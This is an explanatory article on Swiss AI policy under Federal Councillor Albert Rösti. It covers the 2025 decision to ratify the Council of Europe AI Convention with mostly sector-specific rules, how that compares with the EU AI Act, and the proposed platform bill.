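# Albert Rösti and Switzerland's sector-based approach to AI regulation

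## Albert Rösti and the origins of Swiss AI policy, 2022 to 2024

Albert Rösti (born 1967) is a Swiss politician of the right-wing Swiss People's Party and one of the seven members of the Federal Council, Switzerland's government. Since January 2023 he has headed the Federal Department of the Environment, Transport, Energy and Communications (DETEC), whose communications portfolio includes much of the country's policy on artificial intelligence. Switzerland has no general AI law. In February 2025 the Federal Council chose to ratify an international treaty on AI and human rights and to change Swiss law field by field where possible, instead of passing a single AI act as the European Union had done. Rösti's department did the preparatory work, but the Federal Council made the decision collectively, as the Swiss constitution requires.

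### How the Swiss government decides

The Federal Council has seven members and no prime minister. The members come from the four biggest parties, each member heads a department, and they make decisions together at weekly meetings. One of them serves as president each year, which mostly means chairing the meetings. According to *Governing*, the council's official guide to its work, members look for consensus and rarely vote. Once they have decided, every member must defend the decision in public, even if it goes against their own opinion or their party's line.

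The Swiss Federal Council handles some 2,500 items a year, according to its *Decision-making*. Officials in a department draft a proposal, other federal offices comment on it, the department's minister signs the final version, and the other six ministers can respond in writing before it reaches the agenda. A minister therefore has a good deal of influence over what a proposal contains, but is only one of the seven who decide on it.

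This makes it hard to know what a Swiss minister personally thinks, and the Federal Council's minutes stay secret for 30 years. Swissinfo's explainer on the system, *One for all, all for one*, uses Rösti as its example. In 2023 the government campaigned for a law on climate neutrality that his party opposed, and Rösti, who had ties to the oil industry before taking office, backed it. Nobody knows what he would have said as an ordinary politician. As a member of parliament, he also sat on the committee that launched a popular initiative to cut the annual broadcasting fee to 200 francs. As the minister responsible for broadcasting, he argued against it. He told Ackeret (2024), in *Macher im Bundeshaus Nord*, that he stood by his earlier role because he had thought the debate worth having. Anything he says about AI after a Federal Council decision is therefore weak evidence of his own view,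 and statements he made before a decision are somewhat better evidence.

A government decision to legislate is also only the first step in a long process. The Federal Council first sends a draft law out for consultation, giving the cantons (Switzerland's 26 member states), parties and interest groups at least three months to comment. It then revises the draft and submits it to parliament with a detailed explanatory report called a dispatch. Parliament has two chambers with equal powers. The National Council has 200 seats, allocated among the cantons by population, and the Council of States has 46 members, who represent the cantons. In each chamber, a committee examines the bill before the full chamber debates it. If the chambers pass different versions, the bill goes back and forth between them, and if they still disagree after three rounds, a joint conference looks for a compromise. The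 bill fails unless both chambers approve the same text.

Even then, the law may go to a national vote. Opponents can force one by collecting 50,000 signatures within 100 days, according to the Swiss Parliament's guide for visitors, and ch.ch's *How do you make a law* adds that eight cantons acting together can do the same. The whole procedure takes between 12 months and more than ten years, according to the Federal Chancellery, cited in Swissinfo's *How many steps does it take to pass a Swiss law?* The AI bill, which is to carry the treaty into Swiss law, is due for consultation in spring 2027, so nearly all of the procedure is still ahead.

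### Rösti's career and the communications portfolio

Rösti grew up in Kandersteg, a village of about 1,200 people in the Bernese Alps, where his father was a mountain farmer. He studied agronomy at ETH Zurich and wrote a doctoral thesis on the effects of Swiss farm policy. He worked for the canton of Bern's economic affairs department and later headed the national milk producers' association. He sat in the National Council from 2011 to 2022 and was president of the Swiss People's Party from 2016 to 2020. He also ran unsuccessfully for the Council of States and the Bernese cantonal government.

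When Ueli Maurer, the party's minister, resigned in 2022, the party put forward two candidates for his seat. Parliament elected Rösti on 7 December with 131 votes, against 98 for Hans-Ueli Vogt, a former National Council member from Zurich. The ministers divide the departments among themselves, and the longest-serving choose first. Rösti took DETEC, which Simonetta Sommaruga had just vacated.

Nothing in this career suggested that Rösti would work on AI policy. He told Ackeret that of all the fields he took over, he knew least about media policy; his only notable earlier involvement was a motion to keep a radio studio in Bern. He said communications sits in the same department as railways and power stations because DETEC is an infrastructure department, and in media policy too the task is to create the right structures for an industry.

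AI became part of Rösti's portfolio through the Federal Office of Communications (OFCOM), the DETEC office that deals with telecoms and broadcasting. Its officials were already representing Switzerland in international talks on AI when he took over the department. DETEC shares responsibility for AI policy with other departments. According to OFCOM's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Federal Department of Justice and Police (FDJP) is drafting the AI bill with OFCOM and the foreign ministry, while DETEC coordinates legally non-binding measures, such as industry standards and voluntary commitments.

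### What Rösti said in November 2023

Rösti made his first prominent statements on AI ten months into the job. On 2 November 2023 he attended the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, with representatives of the large technology companies and almost 30 countries, including China. He called in general terms for using the opportunities of AI while taking account of its technological, geopolitical and societal risks. He was more specific about the treaty that the Council of Europe was then negotiating, which he promoted as a "unique opportunity" for democratic countries, according to The Swiss Times' *Rösti speaks of opportunities and risks of the technology at AI summit* (2023). Switzerland had a stake in the treaty because a Swiss official was chairing the talks.

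Ten days later, the newspaper *NZZ am Sonntag* published an interview in which Rösti said that AI occupied him very much as media minister. He was "clearly of the opinion" that Switzerland needed AI regulation, though it must not hinder innovation. In Swissinfo's English summary, *Switzerland needs AI regulation, says communications minister*, he also "advocates setting up an appeals body". In the German wording, which Jesus.ch's *Desinformation* quotes, he said more tentatively that the country would probably need "something like" a body for complaints. He did not specify who could complain to it or about what.

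Rösti called adopting the EU's rules a possibility, then added that AI was really a global question and that the United Nations could play a part. His remark about the EU's rules is notable because he is a former president of a party that has fought closer ties with the EU for decades, though it commits him to nothing.

He also reported that everyone at Bletchley had rated disinformation as the greatest risk. He gave the example of voice cloning, saying that anybody could already use AI to make a speaker sound like him and that journalists would find it much harder to establish the truth. This is one participant's account. The resulting declaration, which the UK government (2023) presented as a shared understanding of the opportunities and risks of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), mentions disinformation alongside cybersecurity and biotechnology but does not rank them.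 As the minister responsible for the media, Rösti may have paid most attention to disinformation.

The interview predates any Federal Council decision on how to regulate AI, so it is probably the best public evidence of Rösti's own initial position. But "regulation" could mean a general AI act or a series of amendments to existing laws, and he did not say which he preferred.

### The order of 22 November 2023

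Rösti had told the newspaper that he would give his colleagues an overview of the subject by mid-2024. On 22 November 2023 the Federal Council formally ordered one from DETEC, due by the end of 2024. The German term for such a paper is *Auslegeordnung*, a survey of the whole subject made before any decision.

However, the government narrowed the choice in advance. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council examining regulatory approaches to AI* (2023), which announced the order, called for approaches that build on existing Swiss law and are compatible with two texts then nearing completion, the EU AI Act and the Council of Europe's treaty. The word "compatible" left open how much of either text Switzerland would have to copy. Officials were to look above all at fundamental rights, and also at technical standards, costs and the institutions that each approach would require. OFCOM shared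 the lead with the foreign ministry's Europe Division, a sign that the government saw AI law partly as a matter of relations with the EU. The government said it wanted to be able to commission a concrete proposal for AI regulation in 2025.

The work continued through 2024, mostly out of public view. In March, when the European Parliament passed the AI Act, an OFCOM spokeswoman said the office was analysing its impact, according to The Swiss Times' *Switzerland analyzes the European AI regulation* (2024). In September Rösti chaired a meeting of the government's advisory board on digital policy. Its participants agreed that Switzerland should exploit the opportunities of AI and minimise the risks to society, according to DETEC's *Digital Switzerland advisory committee* (2024). This position was close to what Rösti had said at Bletchley and ruled out few policies. The Federal Council discussed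 the finished overview on 12 February 2025.

### The Council of Europe's AI Convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, including Switzerland, and is separate from the EU. At the beginning of 2022 it set up a committee to write a binding legal framework on AI by November 2023. In April 2022 the committee elected Thomas Schneider, an ambassador and vice-director of OFCOM, as its chair, and on 16 September the Federal Council approved a mandate for the Swiss negotiators, as IEU Monitoring (2022) reported. Rösti was still a member of parliament at the time. When he took over the department, one of its senior officials was already steering the treaty. That gave Switzerland a reason to want the treaty to succeed, though as chair Schneider had to find wording that everyone could accept rather than write a Swiss draft.

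The Council of Europe adopted the text in May 2024 as a framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law (the AI Convention), and opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September (Council of Europe, 2024). It covers AI systems from design to retirement, wherever they could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. States that join must uphold principles including transparency, accountability, non-discrimination, privacy and reliability. People whose rights an AI system has significantly affected must be able to get enough information to contest a decision, and must be able to complain to a competent authority. Rösti's idea of a complaints body resembles this last requirement, although it is unclear whether he had the draft treaty in mind. States must also have procedures for identifying and reducing risks, consider whether some uses call for a ban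 or moratorium, and provide effective, independent oversight.

The convention sets stricter requirements for public bodies than for private companies. Article 3, in the version that the Council of the European Union published, obliges each state to "apply" the convention to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For all other private actors, a state must only "address" the risks and impacts. It can do so by extending the convention's duties to companies or by taking other suitable measures, and it must declare which. The convention therefore covers a police force that uses face recognition, but how it affects a shop using the same software depends largely on the state. Stoyanova's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* links this difference to the setting in which states negotiated the treaty. CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft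 AI Treaty* noted that the Council of Europe's own Parliamentary Assembly regretted the difference. The convention excludes national defence and largely exempts research on systems not yet in use, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security.

The AI Convention is not directly applicable in Switzerland. A treaty becomes part of Swiss law once it is in force for the country, without a separate statute. But a court can decide a case on a treaty provision only if the provision is precise enough to give individuals rights or duties. The AI Convention places obligations on governments, stating that each party "shall adopt or maintain measures" towards a given end. Someone whose loan application an algorithm has rejected could not sue a Swiss bank on that basis. The AI bill is needed because Parliament has to write the concrete rules first.

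The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe members, according to eucrim, a journal of European criminal law. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). This ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a Council of Europe member.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's law, by contrast, applies directly in all 27 member states and sorts uses of AI by how much harm they could do. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most systems, such as spam filters, carry almost no duties.

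| Category | Examples | Consequence | Start date in the 2024 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Social scoring; emotion recognition at work or school; untargeted scraping of facial images | Ban, in some cases with exceptions | 2 February 2025 |
| High risk | Hiring, credit scoring, exams, border control; AI in medical devices and machinery | Risk management, data quality, documentation, human oversight, conformity check before sale | 2 August 2026; for AI in products 2 August 2027 |
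| Transparency risk | Chatbots, deepfakes | Duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
| General-purpose models | Models behind tools such as ChatGPT | Technical documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data; safety testing for the most powerful | 2 August 2025 |

The 2024 text's dates for the high-risk duties are the least certain part of this timetable. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these duties to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in products. A company that breaks one of the bans can be fined up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

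The EU's AI Act can apply to firms based in Switzerland. It covers anyone who puts an AI system on the EU market, as well as providers and professional users outside the EU if people in the EU use the system's output. A Zurich company that sells AI hiring software in Munich has to comply, whatever the Swiss parliament decides. Switzerland could still choose the law for its own market.

In its order of November 2023, the Federal Council described both the AI Convention and the AI Act as horizontal regulation, meaning one set of rules across all fields. The AI Convention is horizontal only in its goals, which a state may meet through a general AI act or through separate clauses in, for example, its data protection and health laws. By contrast, a country that adopted the AI Act would also have to adopt its risk classes, conformity checks and supervisory authorities.

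## The overview of options and the decision of 12 February 2025

The overview that the Federal Council ordered in November 2023 is a 38-page report in German from OFCOM (BAKOM in German), *Auslegeordnung zur Regulierung von künstlicher Intelligenz* (2025). OFCOM and the foreign ministry's Europe Division led the work. The core team also included the Federal Office of Justice, which is part of the FDJP, and the foreign ministry's international lawyers. About 25 federal bodies took part in the wider group. Rösti's department shared the lead, but the overview is the work of officials across the government and is not evidence of his own opinion.

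The overview describes the situation in autumn 2024. It covers only federal law, leaves out subjects such as education and security, and sketches the options without recommending one. In 2019 a working group had told the government that existing law was basically sufficient for AI, but five years later officials concluded that Switzerland needed to act.

### Three aims and the evidence behind them

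Officials judged each option against three aims. The first was to strengthen Switzerland as a place for innovation by giving companies and researchers room to work, access to foreign markets and few obstacles to imports. The second was to protect fundamental rights, including economic freedom. The third was to build public trust in AI, which officials thought would require reliable systems, understandable decisions and a population competent in using the technology.

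The overview describes these aims as complementary, which is optimistic because economic freedom is itself one of the rights in the second aim. A rule that protects job applicants from a company's software therefore also restricts a right of the company. The choice between the options depends largely on how much of this restriction to accept.

For the first of three supporting studies, OFCOM compared 20 countries on six continents and found no clearly dominant approach. Britain and Israel preferred sector-specific regulation because it seemed easier to adapt to a fast-moving technology. Canada, Brazil, South Korea and the EU had chosen horizontal regulation or were working on it. Australia, Japan, Singapore and the United States relied on voluntary guidelines for private companies. All 20 saw a need to act, and most had a national AI strategy or action plan, which Switzerland lacked. Several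 of the laws covered were still drafts, so the comparison has dated.

For the second study, OFCOM asked 66 federal bodies in spring 2024 what they were doing or planning on AI, and 41 replied. Among those that had already started, the federal police was buying a new fingerprint identification system and had written terms on the responsible use of AI into the contract.

Most of the bodies that replied thought sector-specific rules alone would not be enough, and 80 per cent found a cross-sector approach at least "not far-fetched". They argued that questions such as transparency arise in every field, that separate offices would regulate at different speeds and might contradict one another, and that a common approach would make better use of staff and expertise. Their doubts deserve some weight because these offices would have to write the sector-specific rules, although "not far-fetched" is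 weak support and 25 bodies did not answer.

Officials had little economic evidence. They found no reliable figures on the size of the Swiss AI market. OFCOM sent companies a questionnaire about the effects of the EU AI Act but received very few answers, probably because hardly anyone had experience of the act yet.

### The gaps in Swiss law

The third and by far the longest study is the legal analysis by the Federal Office of Justice (Bundesamt für Justiz), *Rechtliche Basisanalyse im Rahmen der Auslegeordnung zu den Regulierungsansätzen* (2024). It assessed, article by article, whether Swiss law already met the AI Convention.

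Existing Swiss law often covered AI already, because it applies to AI as it does to any other technology. A fraudster who uses a deepfake is still committing fraud, and liability law is general enough for courts to deal with most damage that AI causes. Copyright was less clear, because lawyers disagreed on whether training a model on protected works requires permission, but the main gaps were in other areas of law.

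**Transparency.** Under the Data Protection Act, an organisation must tell people when it has made a decision about them by purely automated means, if the decision has legal consequences or affects them significantly. They can then give their side and ask for a human to review the decision. These rules do not apply when a human decides with the help of AI, however important that help is. The EU's Court of Justice took a broader view in December 2023, when it ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily.

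The Bundesamt für Justiz concluded that Swiss transparency rules fall short of the AI Convention, at least for public bodies. It suggested a public register of the AI systems that authorities use and raised the possibility of extending the duty to inform to partly automated decisions, including those of private companies. Swiss law also has no general duty to label AI-generated content.

**Impact assessment.** Under current law, an organisation must assess the consequences before it processes personal data in a way that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The AI Convention requires broader assessments, which cover all human rights as well as democracy and the rule of law, continue after a system goes into use, and apply whether or not the system handles personal data. Software used to decide which neighbourhoods the police patrol might use no personal data, in which case current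 law would not require an assessment.

Switzerland has independent supervisors for particular fields, such as the data protection commissioner, but none has powers that cover everything in the AI Convention. Parliament would have to give one or more of them the task of supervising compliance with the convention, or create a new authority to do it.

The Swiss constitution forbids the state to discriminate. Only its guarantee of equal pay for women and men applies directly between private parties. Other protection against private discrimination depends on various laws. The Gender Equality Act covers sex discrimination at work, including in hiring. The law on disability discrimination mainly binds the state. Other victims must rely on broad provisions, such as the civil law's protection of personality.

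AI makes this patchwork a bigger problem, because software can discriminate without anyone intending it. The Bundesamt für Justiz cites Amazon's hiring program, which, according to a 2018 Reuters report, marked down women's CVs because it reflected ten years of past hiring. Leaving out the applicants' sex did not help, because the program could infer it from other details.

Officials were more cautious about discrimination than about the other gaps. The overview lists transparency, impact assessment and supervision as areas where ratification would require new rules, but stronger protection against discrimination as something the government could examine.

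### The three options

One option was to continue with sector-specific regulation alone, without ratifying the AI Convention. Each office would amend the laws in its own field when it saw a need, without coordination across the government. Officials expected this option to be the cheapest, deal with problems where they arise, need no new institutions and leave companies a lot of freedom. But they also expected offices to give different answers to questions that all fields share, such as how to explain an AI system's decision, which would lead to contradictions and gaps. They thought this would help neither fundamental rights nor public trust, and that Switzerland could meet the three aims "only with difficulty".

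One option was to ratify the AI Convention. Sector-by-sector regulation would continue, with some federal coordination and new rules to close the gaps. Officials argued that this would address the main risks to fundamental rights and keep Switzerland in line with the international standard. They also thought some cross-sector measures would be necessary in any case, and that industry self-regulation would not be enough to satisfy the convention. BAKOM's overview describes a narrower and a wider way of implementing the convention, which differ mainly in what they would require of private companies.

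| | Narrower implementation | Wider implementation |
|---|---|---|
| Public register | AI systems that public bodies use | Possibly private companies' systems too |
| Impact assessments | Public bodies and a limited group of private ones, in less detail | More private companies, in more detail, possibly with an authority's approval |
| Discrimination | No extension of constitutional guarantees | Possibly new rights and duties between private parties |
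| Supervision | Existing authorities, with power to investigate but not to penalise | Possibly power to issue decisions or penalties |
| Coordination | An existing office or a network of offices | Possibly a new office |

The narrower version would cost companies less and protect people less against them.

**Ratifying and aligning with the EU AI Act.** This option would add a general law on AI products, with the EU's risk classes and similar duties for those who make and use AI systems. Its appeal is easier trade with the EU. An agreement between Switzerland and the EU to accept each other's product testing covers about two-thirds of their trade in industrial goods by value. The AI Act affects 12 of the agreement's 20 product sectors, including machinery, lifts and toys, when the products contain AI. The agreement does not cover the act's requirements, so a Swiss manufacturer of a high-risk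 product will need an additional assessment by a body in the EU and a representative there from August 2027, under the act's original timetable.

Copying the act would not remove this obstacle unless the EU agreed to extend the agreement. Officials thought that would be possible in 2028 at the earliest, once a wider package of Swiss-EU treaties was in force. The EU had already refused to update the agreement for medical devices because the wider negotiations had stalled, even though Switzerland had adopted equivalent rules.

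Under this option, Swiss companies that sell only at home would have to meet EU-style requirements, and officials could not say how many companies this would affect. Imports from countries outside the EU would probably face new barriers. In early 2025, these burdens would have been immediate, while the benefit was years away and depended on the EU.

The overview contains no cost estimates for the three options, because officials considered the outlines too general for serious estimates. As a guide to the cost of the third option, they cited the European Commission's 2021 estimates for the AI Act, which were up to 4 to 5 per cent of investment in high-risk AI for compliance and another 2 to 5 per cent for conformity assessments. Companies already subject to the act would probably pay nothing extra.

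### Paris and the Federal Council's decision

Rösti attended the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, just before the Federal Council met. He highlighted AI's opportunities for society and the economy and called for an inclusive global debate, according to the Swiss government's *Federal Councillor Albert Rösti at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit in Paris* (2025). Switzerland also expressed interest in hosting the next summit.

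At Bletchley Park in 2023, Rösti spoke of both opportunities and risks, whereas this account of Paris mentions only the opportunities. The account is a short official paraphrase, so little can be concluded from the difference. It also does not indicate which of the three options he preferred.

On 12 February the Federal Council chose the second option. The Swiss Federal Council's *AI regulation* (2025) announced that Switzerland would ratify the AI Convention and amend its law as needed, while continuing work on rules for sectors such as healthcare and transport. The government wanted the legal amendments to be sector-specific where possible, with cross-sector rules only in areas central to fundamental rights, such as data protection. It also planned non-binding measures alongside the legislation.

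The Federal Council told the FDJP to work with DETEC and the foreign ministry to prepare the AI bill for consultation by the end of 2026. A plan for the non-binding measures, which DETEC coordinates, had the same deadline. The consultation has since been delayed to spring 2027.

"Sector-based" is a slightly misleading name for this policy, because the Federal Council rejected the first option, which was purely sector-based. It chose ratification with a strong preference for sector-specific rules, which seems closest to the narrower implementation in the overview.

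That preference is in some tension with the officials' finding that ratification would require cross-sector measures even under the narrowest approach. The exception for fundamental rights leaves room for such measures, but how much depends on how widely the government interprets it. For instance, a duty to tell people about partly automated decisions could be added to the Data Protection Act, which already applies to every field. This would create a cross-sector rule on AI without a general AI act.

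The decision is consistent with Rösti's call in November 2023 for regulation that did not hinder innovation, though the government did not adopt the EU's rules, which he had called a possibility. It is not clear from the decision whether he argued for the second option or merely accepted it.

### An employer that screens job applicants with AI

Suppose a furniture retailer in Bern uses AI to rank applications for a warehouse job. In a survey of large Swiss companies cited by the Bundesamt für Justiz, about two-thirds used data-driven tools to manage staff, and 39 per cent named recruitment as a purpose, although some of the tools may not count as AI.

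Under existing Swiss law, the retailer may process applicants' data to find out whether they are suited to the job. Using the data for anything else needs a separate justification. Applicants must be able to recognise the purpose, and the retailer may not collect more than is proportionate. Before it processes sensitive data, such as health data, on a large scale, it must carry out a data protection impact assessment. Using a tool that marked down women, as Amazon's did, would break the Gender Equality Act. An applicant marked down because of her age might never find out, and if she did, she would have to rely on more general provisions.

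The retailer has to tell her about the software's role in the decision only if the software rejects applicants by itself. In that case, the retailer must also let applicants respond and have a human review the decision if they ask. It can avoid these duties by getting applicants' express consent, though many legal scholars doubt that consent is really voluntary in employment. The duties do not apply if the software only ranks the applications and a manager makes the final choice, even if the manager relies heavily on the ranking.

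Ratifying the AI Convention would not change the retailer's duties until the AI bill became law, because the convention binds states. The Bundesamt für Justiz also thinks the convention applies to private companies only where fundamental rights have some effect between private parties. Hiring should be covered at least in part, since data protection and gender equality law already apply to it.

Under a narrower implementation, the retailer might have to tell applicants about partly automated decisions too, which would close the gap just described. But it could well be exempt from the new impact assessment, because Parliament could restrict that duty to a small group of companies. Under a wider implementation, the retailer might have to assess the software's effects on fundamental rights, enter it in a public register and be supervised by an authority that can impose penalties.

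The EU AI Act is much more specific. It classes software that filters applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk and puts most of the resulting duties on the company that develops it. An employer using the software must inform the workers affected and their representatives. It must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system, even if a human makes the final decision. An employer that substantially modifies the software or changes its intended purpose can also take on the developer's duties.

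The EU AI Act does not normally bind the retailer if it uses software it bought to recruit only for Bern. That changes if it uses the software to choose staff for a branch in Stuttgart, because the output is then used in the EU. The same applies to a Swiss recruitment agency that ranks candidates for a client in Milan. An applicant for the Bern job who lives in Germany probably does not bring the retailer under the act, since the retailer uses the ranking in Switzerland, but the act is new and the limits of its scope are still uncertain.

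## Signing the convention, reactions and the platform bill, March 2025 to February 2026

Rösti signed the AI Convention for Switzerland during an official visit to Strasbourg on 27 March 2025, six weeks after the Federal Council decided to ratify it. His signature brought the number of signatories to 15, according to the Council of Europe (2025). The Swiss government's *Switzerland signs Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published the day before the signing, presented the signature as reaffirming the country's commitment to the responsible use of AI.

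The convention binds Switzerland only once the Federal Council ratifies it. Signing it showed that the government intends to join, and under general treaty law the government should not undermine the convention's purpose in the meantime. Parliament has to approve the convention before the Federal Council can ratify it, and Switzerland also needs the AI bill to comply with it.

### Reactions to the February decision

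Business groups welcomed the government's choice. Economiesuisse, the country's main business federation, argued in *Gute Nachricht aus dem Bundesrat* (2025) ("good news from the Federal Council") that many Swiss laws were already fit for AI and that lawmakers should fill only specific gaps, field by field. It feared that strict or detailed rules would slow innovation and put Switzerland at a disadvantage to countries with looser ones. It also welcomed the plan for industry agreements alongside legislation.

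The federation wanted Swiss rules to be compatible with the EU's to avoid new trade barriers, but rejected the EU AI Act as a model. These aims are hard to reconcile. A lighter Swiss law could avoid contradicting the AI Act, but exporters of high-risk products would still need the extra assessment in the EU.

The Swiss Bankers Association's *Federal Council decides on regulatory approach to AI in Switzerland* (2025) made a similar case based on banks' experience. Banks use AI to detect fraud and money laundering, identify clients and process documents, and financial supervision rules already apply to these uses. The association considered existing law largely sufficient and wanted an impact assessment before any amendment. It also suggested examining whether the financial sector's rules could apply to all sectors, to ensure fair competition. This would be a form of horizontal regulation,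 but it would cost banks little because they already follow these rules.

Civil society organisations told *Republik*, a Swiss online magazine, that negotiators had watered down the convention under pressure from the United States and that Switzerland had helped them. Min Li Marti, a Social Democratic member of the National Council, repeated the accusation in an interpellation, a parliamentary question that the Federal Council has to answer. She complained that the convention, in its minimum form, binds only public bodies.

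### Marti's questions and the government's answers

The Federal Council replied on 14 May 2025. According to the machine-translated text in datenrecht.ch's *Interpellation Marti (25.3199)*, it said that Switzerland had taken an active part in the negotiations and achieved the aims of its mandate. It explained that the flexible wording on private companies was meant to accommodate different legal systems, especially outside Europe, so that more countries could ratify the convention. It added that such differences mattered for Switzerland too.

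The government neither confirmed nor denied the accusation in this reply. It conceded that negotiators chose looser wording to attract countries outside Europe, which is compatible with what the critics said, but it did not mention American pressure or say what the Swiss delegation argued for. It also did not answer Marti's question about whether it was sensible to make concessions to a country that might never ratify.

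Its other answers were uneven.

| Subject | Marti's question | The Federal Council's answer | Does it meet the question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private firms | Will Switzerland do only the minimum? | Rules will mainly affect public bodies, and companies where necessary if fundamental rights are at stake | Partly; it leaves open which companies and which duties |
| Bans | Is it unnecessary to prohibit uses such as social scoring? | Bans are possible, but it is too early to name any | No |
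| Product safety and liability | Why are there no general rules? | No horizontal law on AI product safety; rules for particular sectors remain possible | On product safety, yes; it does not mention liability |
| Training data | Why is there no provision? | The subject is not directly within the convention's scope; separate work will examine copyright | Yes, but without a position on what the rules should be |
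| Market access | What legal certainty do Swiss firms have in Europe? | They must follow the AI Act there; copying it would not guarantee easier access | Largely |
| Timing | Why wait until the end of 2026? | Drafting a law of this size takes time, as does assessing its impact | Yes |

The Federal Council had ordered the AI bill only three months earlier, so it could hardly have listed every duty for companies. The question about social scoring was easier, because the Federal Council could have said whether it objected to the practice in principle without settling the wording of a ban. The AI Convention requires states to consider bans, so the Federal Council will have to return to the question.

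Marti also asked why the government had put innovation ahead of human rights. It replied that its policy aims ranked equally. When she asked about sustainability, the government admitted that the overview had not covered the subject, but said it had supported a parliamentary request for a study of AI's electricity use.

On training data, the translated answer says that the government "will not accept" a motion by Petra Gössi on protecting intellectual property against AI misuse. This may be a translation error, because it fits badly with the promise elsewhere in the answer to examine the same subject.

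Parliament soon faced the copyright problem again, in a bill to make large technology companies pay for journalistic content. The Federal Council proposed it in June 2025. Netzwoche's *Parlament will KI-Anbieter in die Pflicht nehmen* (2025) reports that both chambers sent the bill back because they wanted it to take account of AI. If a chatbot summarises an article, readers may never visit the newspaper's site, and a law written for search results might not cover the summary. The government has to examine how AI is changing search engines, platforms and payment for journalism. The second chamber may not have voted until 2026, since the digital industry association Swico lists the bill under that year's spring session in its review of parliamentary business, *Sessionsrückblick Frühjahrssession 2026* (2026).

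### What the platform bill would require

The Federal Council published the platform bill on 29 October 2025, two and a half years after announcing that it wanted to regulate large platforms. The explanatory report from Rösti's department, BAKOM's *Vorentwurf des Bundesgesetzes über Kommunikationsplattformen und Suchmaschinen (VE-KomPG)* (2025), argues that a few foreign companies decide by their own rules what people in Switzerland may say and see in important parts of the internet. Users have little protection if a company deletes their posts or closes their accounts.

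The EU already gives users such protection through its Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024. In a study for the Swiss government, the consultancy Ecoplan doubted that all platforms would voluntarily extend this protection to Switzerland. It expected platforms to do so only where treating Swiss users differently would cost more. This is the department's official case for the bill and may not be Rösti's own.

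The bill covers commercial platforms on which users publish content for others, such as Facebook, X and YouTube, and search engines such as Google. It applies to a service, wherever the company is based, if at least 10 per cent of Switzerland's resident population, currently about 900,000 people, use the service at least once a month, averaged over six months. The bill excludes private chats, online marketplaces, newspapers' comment sections and non-profit services such as Wikipedia, but it can cover open channels on Telegram or WhatsApp.

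Suppose YouTube blocks a Swiss user's video after someone reports it as incitement to hatred. YouTube would have to inform the user, give reasons and disclose any automated tools it had used, including AI. The user would have at least six months to complain to YouTube, which could use AI to process the complaint but would need a person to check every decision. The user could also go straight to an approved dispute body, which would normally have 90 days to finish the case. YouTube would pay for the procedure, even if it won, unless the user had acted in bad faith. YouTube would not have to accept the result, and either side could still go to court.

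BAKOM notes that the platform bill's duty to disclose automated tools, unlike the Data Protection Act, would also cover decisions that people make with the help of software. Someone whose video YouTube removed would therefore learn about the use of AI, while a job applicant whom an employer rejected after an AI ranking might not.

Platforms would also have to give users a simple way to report suspected hate speech, including defamation, insults and incitement to hatred. The 2025 draft did not cover other illegal content, such as copyright infringements. It did not let the authorities delete posts, and companies could still write their own rules on what to allow. Officials acknowledged that platforms might remove too much, because they can be liable for leaving illegal material online but not for deleting legal material. The complaints procedure and a duty to decide carefully are meant to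 limit such removals.

Platforms and search engines would have to label advertising, disclose the main criteria for targeting it and keep a public archive of advertisements for a year after their last appearance. If they use recommendation systems, they would have to publish the most important criteria and their weighting, and offer at least one version that does not rely on profiling the user. Every year, they would also have to assess the risks their services pose to fundamental rights, public debate, elections and public health, but the 2025 draft did not require them to reduce those risks. Independent evaluators would check compliance, and researchers could apply for access to data.

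OFCOM would enforce the law. It could impose penalties of up to 6 per cent of a company's average worldwide annual turnover for serious breaches, and up to 1 per cent for lesser ones. If other measures failed, it could order Swiss telecoms companies to restrict access to a service for up to 30 days, and renew the order if the breach continued. The regulated companies would also pay for their own supervision.

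### Whether the bill covers AI chatbots

The 2025 draft did not clearly cover chatbots such as ChatGPT. It treated a search engine as a service whose main purpose is to let people search the internet on any subject and see various results. A chatbot has many other uses and often generates a single answer. Bodoky, writing for the Swiss online retailer Digitec, concluded that ChatGPT and Gemini were unaffected. The Swiss Pirate Party (Piratenpartei, 2026) asked the government to add chatbots because people increasingly use them to find information and they could displace search engines.

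In October 2026 the Federal Council decided that the bill would apply to AI-based search engines, as Corriere del Ticino's *Per la protezione dei minori arrivano nuove regole* (2026) reported. The bill should therefore cover a service that mainly answers questions by searching the web, if enough people use it. It is less clear whether it would cover a general chatbot that searches only some of the time, which will depend on the definition in the final bill. From the start, the bill covered the AI that large platforms use to recommend posts, target advertisements or moderate content.

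### The consultation and the bill's present status

The government received 214 responses between October 2025 and February 2026. Netzwoche's *Bundesrat will mehr Jugendschutz in geplanter Plattformregulierung* (2023), updated in October 2026, counts 136 in favour, 53 against, 13 neutral and 12 that took no position. Twenty-two cantons supported the bill, while Schwyz and Thurgau opposed it. Google and Meta rejected it, Microsoft leaned against it and TikTok gave no verdict.

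The Centre, the Social Democrats, the Greens, the Green Liberals and the Evangelical People's Party supported the platform bill. Rösti's own Swiss People's Party, the Liberals (FDP) and the small Federal Democratic Union opposed it. Opponents' concerns included freedom of expression and information, according to the news report *Bundesrat will Jugendschutz ausbauen* (2026). As with the climate law in 2023, Rösti is responsible for a government bill that his party opposes.

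economiesuisse (2026) supported the aim of enforcing existing Swiss law online and approved of the draft's narrow focus, provided that it did not create new restrictions on lawful communication. Legal scholars at the University of Zurich's Digital Society Initiative thought that it was too narrow. They wanted some duties to apply to non-commercial services and warned that very large closed groups could escape the law. The Piratenpartei, although it wanted to add chatbots, asked for a narrower definition of platforms to keep messaging services out.

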